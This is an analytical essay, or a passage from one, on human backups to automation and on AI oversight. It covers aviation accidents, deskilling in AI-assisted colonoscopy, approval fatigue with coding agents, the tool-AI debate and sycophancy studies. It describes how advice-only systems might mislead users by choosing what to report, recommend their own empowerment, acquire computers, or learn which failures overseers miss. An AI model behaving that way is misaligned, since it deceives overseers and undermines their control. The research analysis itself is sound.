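Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to recommend a choice. The experiment compared five arrangements, ranging from no help to full automation, with advice and joint decisions in between. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. The researchers measured how long they took and asked questions to test their "situation awareness", or how well they knew and understood what was going on.

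Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Those who worked with automation could report the basic facts of the task as well as those who worked by hand, but they understood less about what those facts meant for the journey. The problem was worst under full automation, and keeping participants partly in control reduced it. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working out an answer to watching the automation produce one.

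This suggests that a backup can fall behind well before her skills have had time to fade. The problem in this experiment was delay, which was also Wiener's main worry. The task was a simple simulation, though, so the result does not show how long a pilot or plant operator would need.

People can also misunderstand which task they have given the machine. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg. SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, says the crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

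The evidence is mixed on whether a middle level of automation solves the problem of passive watching by keeping the person involved. Designers therefore cannot assume that any one level is safest. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later laboratory study, found that people benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked. When it failed, people who had left the actions to it recovered less well. Performance was also worse when the person and the machine drew up the options together than when either did so alone. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* also describes the results of such studies as somewhat mixed. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, agree with a colleague that the usual models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

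### Two flights

Aviation has the best records of what happens when a human backup has to act, because investigators can compare cockpit recordings with the aircraft's data. Two accidents involving Airbus A330s ended very differently.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. According to the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigator, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was otherwise sound, and correct readings returned within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose.

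A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but nobody in the cockpit recognised the stall. The warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the system treated its own data as invalid and the warning stopped, so it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, too late to work out what had happened. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

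The BEA found that neither co-pilot had received training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. This fits Bainbridge's argument, except that she described operators who lose a skill, and these pilots had never had the chance to practise this one.

Eight months earlier, on 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three flight-data units began to send false readings. The flight control computers reacted as though the nose were dangerously high and pushed it down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced this to a flaw in the computers' software, which usually filtered out false readings but could let them through if they came at a particular interval. The captain, who was already flying by hand, pulled back on his control stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. The computers' command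 ended within about two seconds, and he levelled the aircraft after it had dropped 650 feet.

It dived again less than three minutes later, and he recovered again. The crew could not work out the cause and did not trust the computers, so they diverted to an airfield at Learmonth and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. The dives injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, but everybody survived.

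The human backup worked better on the Qantas flight because the fault was impossible to miss, the correct response was the natural one, and the captain already had his hand on the controls. General alertness had little to do with it. He still could not prevent the injuries, because the computers briefly overrode him. On the Air France flight, the crew first had to work out which instruments to trust, and the natural response made things worse. A human backup may therefore be much better at handling some machine failures than others, so a single catch rate, like the 90% in the calculation, can hide the failures that matter most.

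Two accidents cannot show how often backups succeed. Crews correct many smaller faults without an accident, and investigators rarely write separate reports on these successes.

### A tool can also erode skill

A study of colonoscopies suggests that tools are no safer than autopilots in this respect, even though autopilots act by themselves. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor decides whether to examine or remove them. The software is a tool by most of the tests in earlier sections.

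*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

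Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

The study did not assign clinics to AI at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre, 2025). A heavier workload could lower detection by itself. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. They accept that this could have affected the results.

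Another figure adds to the doubt. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI. This was also below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Perhaps the software only partly made up for a loss of skill, but a change in the patients or the workload could also have lowered both later rates, with and without AI.

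Even if AI caused the fall, it may have reduced doctors' effort rather than their ability. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who become used to AI may be less motivated and less focused without it. This matters for a human backup because a doctor can renew her effort as soon as she knows she is on her own, but would need retraining to recover a lost skill.

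A larger study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies across three periods: before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

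| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using it than before. The design is stronger than that of the Polish study, since the researchers planned it in advance and each doctor served as her own comparison. But it does not rule out a loss somewhat smaller than the one in Poland, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian doctors also knew that the software had gone, while the Polish doctors could expect it back on another day.

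Learning with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better later results among trainees who had learned with the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one. So far, this evidence supports at most the claim that a tool can plausibly erode an expert's unaided performance, but does not always do so.

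### Supervising coding agents

Supervising an agent is more demanding than supervising a box on a screen. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using AI agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them.

They argue first that the user of an agent has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's actions and foresee the consequences, all at once. The record she would have to check includes plans, reasoning, calls to other programs and the results, and it grows faster than she can read it. After approving many requests in a row, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent also does the work that used to keep her knowledge fresh, so over time she becomes less able to judge a request even when she reads it.

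Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers took shortcuts when overseeing coding agents. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct. They became "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. They also relied too much on the agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language, where they were least able to check its work.

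These shortcuts are sometimes sensible. Running tests is often a better check than reading code, and nobody could supervise an agent without trusting something. But if the same agent writes the plan, the code and the tests, and it misunderstands what the developer wants, all three may be wrong yet consistent with one another.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. AI developers often count a user's approval as a sign of success and train the next version on it. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, so training makes confident, easily skimmed output more likely, and such output is harder to question. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend to miss. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop only as a possibility, and nobody appears to have measured the whole of it.

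The slogan also goes further than the evidence because most of the findings concern people who use automation to do their work, and few concern people whose only job is to supervise it. If the Polish doctors lost anything, it was the ability to find adenomas unaided, which is different from the ability to tell when the software is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues reply in effect that agents merge the two roles, since the person who delegates the task must also approve it. That is true of a developer working alone, but an organisation could separate the roles, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

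Another objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These points explain why adaptation might be slow, but they don't show that practice with agents cannot help, and the Norwegian results suggest that feared losses may not appear.

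### What might keep a backup effective

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. They do not test these remedies, and they think no single one would be enough. Earlier research gives reasons for both hope and doubt about several of them.

Some remedies make the person think before she approves. She might record her own answer before she sees the agent's, which protects her from anchoring and makes the second check somewhat more independent. But she then does much of the work twice. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their load. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may also dislike systems that curb their reliance on AI. A company that sells such a system may therefore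 lose customers to one that does not.

A lighter version is to ask the developer a question at important moments, such as what assumption their approval rests on. Plants made operators write down readings in logbooks to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge was sceptical because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a developer can probably type "the tests pass" without thinking.

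Asking people less often may work better than asking them harder questions. An organisation can decide in advance what the agent may do alone, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and group related actions into one review. This saves people's attention for the decisions that need it, but somebody has to predict which decisions those are. That can be hard. Each of the Secretary Agent's refusals, for example, looked harmless on its own.

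Planting known errors in the agent's output addresses the problem of rarity. If a reviewer meets 10 real errors in 1,000 cases and her employer adds 20 planted ones, she has something to find about every 33 cases instead of every 100. Her employer also learns her catch rate, which the calculation depends on. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. Telling the reviewer afterwards which errors were planted would reduce that problem, but planting would not help with kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

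Other measures track how long a reviewer spends on each decision and how often she disagrees. A reviewer who approves increasingly complex actions in less and less time has probably stopped checking, but fewer objections may also mean that the agent has improved. Planting errors for her to catch can show which explanation is right. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results for other purposes. Once a measure affects a reviewer's pay, she also has a reason to improve her score without checking more carefully, for example by leaving each request open for an extra minute.

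Regular practice without the machine has the broadest support in principle. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impossible. The Air France accident shows what can happen when pilots have never practised the situation they face. Mitchell and colleagues recommend alternating between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The Polish clinics did roughly this. After the software arrived, their doctors did nearly half of their examinations without it, but their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating is not enough, and practice may have to include feedback on what the person missed.

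The remaining proposals concern the reviewer's job more than the screen she uses. They include breaks, shared shifts, training in the errors to expect, and choosing a reviewer who knows the subject and gains nothing when the agent's work is approved. These measures work even when the reviewer cannot tell that her attention is failing. But they are expensive, and an employer who bought an agent to save labour has a reason to skimp on them. A law that requires competent oversight can make an employer appoint a reviewer, but the reviewer still needs enough time to read the agent's work.

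Some failures are over before a person can act, however much support that person has. Bainbridge advised shutting the process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. Where it isn't, and a failure takes only seconds, she thought engineers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

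## Would a powerful AI that only gives advice be safe?

A less drastic option than not building a dangerous machine is to let it only give advice, so that nothing happens until a person acts. Holden Karnofsky, who used Google Maps as his example of tool AI, proposed this arrangement for AI at least as capable as people. Much of the argument that followed depends on why a route planner is harmless. A far more powerful system could be harmless in the same way if the reason is that the planner only displays routes. But if the planner is harmless because it deals only with roads, the comparison is little help in judging a system that can plan anything.

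### One program, two last lines

In 2011 Karnofsky was assessing the Singularity Institute, a non-profit whose researchers expected very capable AI to be an agent and wanted to work out which goals would be safe to give it. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, argued by phone and email over whether such an AI had to act at all. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, thought the institute's work important. Karnofsky sketched the program he had in mind, which in simplified form is:

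```
score = what the user wants, worked out from the request
for each possible action:
    outcome = prediction(action, data)
    if score(outcome) is the highest so far: best = action
report(best)
```

The programmers fix the data and the list of possible actions before the program runs. The program's last line opens a display, like the one in Google Maps, that breaks the best action into parts and predicts what would happen at each stage. A user who dislikes the result can change the request and run the program again. If a programmer replaces `report(best)` with `execute(best)`, the same program becomes an agent.

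Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, turned the sketch into a general definition:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the existing data | The same |
| Step 2 | Summarise the calculation for the user: the action, its likely effects along the way, and other actions that score well | Carry out the action |

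His case for building the tool has four premises:

- Programmers can separate the calculation from the execution.
- A system that only reports has no motive to deceive.
- People can judge the report before they act on it.
- Such a system would still be extremely useful.

If all four hold, nobody has to find safe goals for an agent before building powerful AI. Karnofsky thought researchers could even use the tool to work out how to make an agent safe.

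He did not think it would be safe in anyone's hands. In the emails he called it "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried most about someone using it to take over the world. Tallinn agreed that misuse was a danger. Like Phoenix and Drexler's nanofactory, the tool was meant to prevent accidents, but its owner could still use it to make a weapon.

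### Tools, oracles, genies and sovereigns

Karnofsky insisted that his tool was not an "oracle". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that word for one of four classes of AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

| Class | What it does | What is left to a person | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Asking, and deciding what to do with the answer | Search engine |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Giving each command | Industrial robot |
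| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for commands | Setting the aims at the start | Automated trading system |
| Tool | Varies, but its design does not include pursuing a goal | Directing each use | Spreadsheet |

The comparison to a spreadsheet is Bostrom's, and the others come from a reader's comment on *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes for people reading Bostrom's book together.

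"Oracle" describes what a system outputs, while "tool" describes how it works inside. A pocket calculator is both. But an oracle could also be an agent whose only permitted action is to answer. Karnofsky thought that earlier writers on oracles had assumed this kind, an AI with its own aims that people try to confine. Such an oracle might have a reason to mislead them. Grace places each class of system on two scales, how goal-directed it is and how much say people keep while it runs. This allows for an "autonomous tool", such as a program that reads scientific papers and writes popular books all day without aiming at any particular result.

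Each class can imitate the others. A user could ask an oracle for the source code of a genie, or command a genie only to answer questions. Bostrom therefore treats the classes as different sets of precautions, and thinks they could ultimately bring about much the same things. An oracle is the easiest to confine. A genie will accept a "stop" command after an ordinary mistake, but not if completing the previous command has become its overriding aim. But he does not rank the oracle as clearly the safest, because it gives its operator great power, whereas people could in principle build a sovereign that favours nobody.

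### Separating calculation from execution

Karnofsky supported the first premise with examples of existing software. Watson, IBM's quiz program, answered questions aloud on television, but it could also display its best candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring actions before taking any. Yudkowsky (2012) answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that Karnofsky was thinking only of software that people notice. A computer reallocates its memory, and a car changes its fuel mix, without first suggesting the change to anyone. This is a fair correction, but it shows only that programmers often choose to let software act, whereas Karnofsky's premise was that they don't have to.

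Tallinn worried that a tool could easily be turned into an agent. Somebody could write a short "master program" that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to achieve some goal (in his example, removing the oxygen from the atmosphere), and then sends it. Karnofsky conceded that this would probably produce an agent, but he thought that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Driverless taxis have since become a business, and the scaffold that turns a language model into an agent does much the same job as Tallinn's master program. Karnofsky was right that designers can leave out the step that turns advice into action, but he underestimated how tempting it would be to include it.

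The calculation might also have effects of its own. Tallinn asked what would guarantee that a tool given an extremely hard mathematical problem would not take over more computers to solve it. Karnofsky replied that a prediction is only a formula applied to data, and that people predict the results of actions all the time without performing them.

Bostrom argues that a powerful enough search needs a plan for where to look, what data to gather and how to use the available computers. If the program also finds that plan by searching, and can carry it out, the plan may include acquiring more computers or getting rid of anyone who might interrupt. This could happen because the search keeps whatever scores well, even if the program has no will or ambition. He describes an experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits by trial and error and tested them on a real circuit board. The researchers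 wanted an oscillator, which produces a regular signal, but they had left out the capacitor, a part that seemed indispensable. The program found a design that used the tracks on the board as an aerial, picked up signals from nearby personal computers and amplified them.

The circuit could exploit those computers only because the researchers tested it in the same room, which suggests limiting what a search can reach. Bostrom lists such limits for an oracle, including a stored copy of the internet instead of a live connection and a fixed number of computing steps. Karnofsky's tool likewise treats its data as fixed, and if it needs more data, it displays a proposal for collecting it. These limits make a system safer but also restrict what it can find out.

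Language models are also harder to inspect than the program Karnofsky described in 2011. He expected people to work out how the human brain makes predictions and then write the prediction function themselves. He thought that trial and error could not produce general intelligence without a perfect simulation of the world. Developers instead trained neural networks on text, and the resulting models have no separate lines of code for predicting, scoring and reporting. Developers can still withhold the scaffold, so that the model only produces text on a screen, but they cannot read off what the network is scoring, which they could have done with Karnofsky's program.

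### Choosing what to tell the user

Yudkowsky's main objection concerns the innocent-looking line `report(best)`. Suppose a health ministry asks for the best way to reduce deaths from malaria, and the answer is a plan with 10,000 steps. Nobody will read them all, so the program needs a criterion for selecting what to show. Any criterion that refers to the user turns the report into an action on the user's mind. Even a passive-sounding instruction such as "describe the consequences to the user" becomes, when written out for a computer, something like "predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs, and choose the explanation that brings them closest to the truth".

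The obvious criteria for scoring the program's explanations all have flaws. If it scores them by how happy the user is, it will favour whatever pleases. If it scores them by whether the outcome is good, it may favour a falsehood that leads people to do what its formula counts as good. Scoring them by whether the user ends up with accurate beliefs seems safest, but Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example of how this could fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program tells him it is nearly certain that he will soon die, he kills himself in despair, and the program records an accurate prediction and a disease removed at no cost.

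Karnofsky's best defence is that his program searches for plans, and does not search for messages. The difference shows up in a made-up case where plan B scores higher than plan A but has a side effect that most users would reject:

| Report | Score if carried out | Chance that the user agrees | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described in full | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Plan B, described in full | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
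| Plan B, without its side effect | 10 | 90% | 9.0 |

A program that ranks plans by what they would achieve if carried out puts plan B first and describes it in full, and the appalled user picks plan A. If the program instead ranks reports by what is likely to happen after somebody reads them, it sends the third report, which deceives the user even though the program has no desire to deceive. The premise about motives therefore holds only if programmers keep the reader's reaction out of the score.

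*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) explains why it is hard to make an AI safe by limiting it to advice. People have to carry out the plan, so an accurate prediction of its results must include whether they will go through with it. A plan that starts with killing several people, one after another, would score badly because people would stop after the first deaths. Plans score well if people never want to stop them, or can't. Programmers could avoid this by telling the tool to assume that people will follow every step. The tool would then not favour seductive plans, but it would often recommend plans that fail when somebody refuses to carry out a step.

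Another remedy, found in proposals for predictors trained for honesty, is to score reports only on whether their statements turn out to be true, ignoring what readers do with them. This removes the incentive to lie but does not settle what to leave out. A long plan has many accurate summaries, and a minister might approve the plan after reading one and reject it after reading another. A fixed format helps, as when a route planner always gives the distance and the time. But Armstrong points out that if the fixed definition of a good summary omits something important, such as people's autonomy, the search may sacrifice it without the loss appearing in the report. He calls summarising "nearly the entirety of the problem". People cannot solve this by choosing the best of several summaries, because they do not know what the summaries leave out. They can practise on small plans they fully understand,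 but success there may not carry over to plans that affect the whole world.

### When the best advice is to build an agent

An AI that only gives advice may honestly recommend that its owner let it act, which would remove the restriction that made it safe. *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) argues that the AI's plans can draw on its owner's money, staff and influence, and also on the AI itself, which may be the most capable of these resources. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to give the AI that goal and let it act.

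If a company has 10,000 invoices and a clerk takes two minutes to check and pay each one, the work takes 333 hours, or a week for more than eight people. If the company asks an AI that only gives advice for the cheapest way to pay them, the top suggestion will probably be to let the software pay them. Armstrong adds that the plan might instead be a complicated scheme that creates an agent as a side effect, or it might bring the owner back for advice so often that the tool is in effect making the decisions. The "want" in his title is a figure of speech, since the argument depends only on which plan scores highest.

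Some of Armstrong's readers were unconvinced. One wrote that if you ask Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells, it doesn't send you to Timbuktu, and that a tool instructed to suggest a plan and stop will stop. Armstrong answered that the tool could still suggest "make me an agent" before it stopped. The reader is right about Google Maps, which can only suggest routes, but a general planner can also suggest writing and running software. Programmers could exclude plans that create agents, provided they can recognise the ones that do so indirectly. The owner can also reject a plan that openly recommends creating an agent, so the danger depends largely on whether people can tell what a plan would do.

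### Checking the answer

Yudkowsky doubted that people could check a powerful AI's advice. In his example, a tool reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. When the user asks why, the answer involves several claims: the sequence yields a particular chain of amino acids, the chain folds into a particular shape, this shape acts on the tumour, and the protein does no serious harm elsewhere. Yudkowsky wrote that people could not verify even the claim about folding for themselves.

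That part of the example is out of date. Software can now predict the folded shapes of many proteins, and a laboratory can make the protein and test whether it attaches to its target. People can therefore catch many errors in a molecule they could never have designed. Checking that nothing else will go wrong is much harder. If the protein kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that a trial with 3,000 patients will include no such death (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Ordinary drugs carry this risk too, but chemists do not choose them from billions of candidates by a score that rewards passing the trial. A search that did so might well select a molecule whose harm appears only after the trial, and again this would not require any intent to harm.

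Asking for reasons does not always help. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose full reason for moving a pawn was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If the programmers require every plan to be understandable, they add another criterion that refers to the user's mind, and the search may satisfy it with explanations that only feel clear. Grace also doubts that previews would catch the worst mistakes. The AI can warn a user about a feature of a plan only if it has enough information to flag the feature as a possible problem but is still unsure whether she would mind. If it is wrong about what she values, it will not draw her attention to the right detail.

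Bostrom is more hopeful about answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A mathematical proof may take genius to discover, but a simple mechanical procedure can verify it. When checking every answer would take too much work, people can check a random sample. If 5% of a tool's answers were wrong, 60 answers chosen at random would all be right less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so 60 correct answers are good evidence that most of the rest are right. But Bostrom points out that some answers are beyond anyone's power to check, and a deceptive oracle could be truthful only about the answers people can check. He also suggests building several oracles with different code and data, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. As with a human backup, this works to the extent that their errors are independent, and systems that learned from much the same text probably share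 many mistakes.

### How much a tool could do

The further a tool's advice goes beyond what people could have worked out themselves, the more valuable it is and, except for proofs, the harder it is to judge. Tallinn put this to Karnofsky as a dilemma. Either the system is safe because it falls well below human level in some crucial respect, such as programming or predicting people, or it is a full oracle that looks safe only because the examples are narrow. Bostrom similarly remarks that ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended, and that these failures are tolerable because the software is weak.

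Karnofsky did not accept the dilemma. He thought a system could be intelligent enough to cure every disease and still be unable to improve its own method of prediction, since evolution had refined the human version over millions of years of trial and error. Even if it could improve itself, its owners could choose to use it for medicine instead. By the end of the exchange, Tallinn put the probability of the whole scenario below 10%, and probably below 1%. The scenario required that the first AI to match people be a tool of this kind, that it have no side effects, and that nobody use it to build an agent. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but captured his main intuitions.

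The usefulness premise is easier to defend for tools of moderate power. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, describes a later proposal by Drexler, the nanotechnology writer, for a future with many separate AI services. One might translate, another design rockets and another advise governments. Each would be better than any person at its own job but would have no plans beyond it. People would get most of the benefits of AI and could use the services to detect and contain any dangerous agent that somebody eventually built.

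Alexander found this appealing but had doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from and seem to need a general understanding of the world. Drexler answered that a system could have such understanding and still be a service. Alexander also wondered whether thinking can always stay free of agency, since a good researcher constantly decides what to read next and whom to ask. Armstrong had made a related argument that when a plan requires experiments, an agent can run them and learn from them, while a tool has to wait for somebody to report the results. Drexler expected different AIs for different jobs, but technology has moved away from this since 2019, and a single language model now translates, writes code and gives medical advice. A company can still sell it as separate services, each with its own limits, but those limits come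 from the surrounding software and training, not from the model being narrow.

### Flattery from systems that only produce text

Researchers can test parts of this argument on chatbots that only produce text, at least at modest levels of ability. The most relevant evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that each of these writers was in the wrong, but the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Across the study, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The version published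 in *Science* in 2026 gives this figure as 49% and reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

In one experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had adapted to be either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain the results.

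These results count against the idea that advice is safe as long as the adviser has no motive to deceive. Even if the models weren't planning anything, training on users' approval makes that approval part of how a model chooses its replies, and the result is roughly what Yudkowsky's argument would predict. The results also cast doubt on the premise that people can judge a report, because participants preferred the version that told them less about the other side. The study has no bearing on whether developers can keep calculation separate from execution, or on how useful a tool would be.

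Flattery is very different from the seductive master plans that Armstrong imagined. The participants only reported their intentions, and the researchers did not observe whether they later apologised. The experiment also compared two chatbots with each other, so the blunter one may have caused some of the gap by talking people into feeling guilty. The human judgements in the study came from forum members and advice columnists, and probably reflect American norms.

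The blunter chatbot is evidence for Karnofsky's side. Cheng and colleagues made it by adapting a model, which suggests that developers can change the criterion when they choose to. But users rated it lower, so a developer who relies on user ratings to choose between versions will pick the more flattering one.

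## The pressure to remove the human

If users prefer the more flattering of two chatbots, a company that refuses to flatter them may lose customers. Competition may also affect the larger choice of whether an AI advises people or acts without them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which the pseudonymous American essayist Gwern Branwen first published in 2016, gives two largely independent reasons to expect that AIs that act will outcompete those that only advise. It argues that people slow a process down, and that a system that can act also learns better.

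### The slowest step

Suppose an AI takes 10 minutes to prepare a decision on an insurance claim, and an employee takes another 10 minutes to review it. If the AI becomes faster and the employee does not, her review takes up more and more of the total. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If one step takes a share h of the original time and everything else becomes s times faster, then

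overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is 0.5, so even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed.

| AI's time per claim | Review | Total | Speed-up so far | Further speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 | 2 times |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 1.8 times | 11 times |
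| 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 2.0 times | 101 times |

The employee works as fast in the last row as in the first, but the insurer now has far more to gain by removing her. Gwern concludes that a company may eventually replace its reviewers with an AI, even one that is worse in many other respects.

Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, a firm could never become more than twice as fast, and its rivals would beat it to deals. Firms therefore leave people out of these decisions and accept that nobody may be able to step in quickly. In 2012, faulty software at one of these firms, Knight Capital, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

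The law limits how fast a single claim can go through, but an insurer can still process more claims by hiring more reviewers. So the bottleneck is most serious where each step has to wait for the one before it, as in trading or when an AI agent needs 200 approvals in a row. At a minute each, those approvals would take more than three hours.

In other work, whether to keep the human is mostly a question of cost. Suppose an insurer has an employee review an AI's decisions on claims, at $10 per review. If the AI errs in 1% of claims and the employee catches 90% of those errors, she prevents nine errors per 1,000 claims for $10,000, so her work pays for itself if an error costs more than about $1,100. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, an error has to cost more than about $11,000. As the AI improves, review therefore becomes unprofitable for cheap mistakes long before expensive ones. But the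 insurer counts only the costs it bears. If most of the harm falls on customers whose claims it wrongly refuses, it will drop the review too early.

Gwern adds that people usually want advice only as a means to a result. Someone who asks for directions, for example, would often rather just arrive. He accepts that regulation, unusual cases and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but thinks "the pressure will always be there".

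### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Gwern's second argument is that a system that can choose its own data needs less of it than one that must learn from whatever people provide. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. If it fixes its tests in advance, it needs about 1,000 of them. If it chooses each test based on the last result, it can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range each time. Ten tests are then enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

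Some things are almost impossible to learn without acting. A record of random movements by a robot arm will probably not include a single successful grip, so a program that studies the record has no successful example to learn from. A robot that tries a grip, sees how it fails and adjusts can learn to grip. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became better than any human only by playing against itself.

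In the essay, Gwern counts several kinds of choice as agency. A neural network can choose which part of a picture to process most carefully, a training program can choose which examples to use next, and a robot can choose what to pick up. Only the robot needs to be able to act outside the computer. Language models rely heavily on attention, which weights some parts of a text more than others, but when a chatbot is built on one, its user still takes every action. AlphaGo learned by acting, but its owners could have frozen the finished program and used it only to suggest moves to a human player. Acting remains an advantage after training mainly where the world keeps changing or the answer requires new experiments.

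Gwern also offers a "trivial proof". An agent can always choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool. It should therefore do at least as well as a tool, and better where actions help. He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

The proof depends heavily on its first assumption. Suppose that acting is 2 points better than advising in half of all cases and 50 points worse in the other half. An agent that always chooses correctly beats a tool by 1 point per case on average. If it wrongly acts in 5% of the bad cases, its average is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 50 = −0.25, and the tool is better. The proof shows that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, but not that developers will find that agent or that the score counts every harm. An owner who relies on an agent to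 limit itself to advice also loses the protection of a tool, which cannot act even if it misjudges the case.

### Getting the same abilities from separate services

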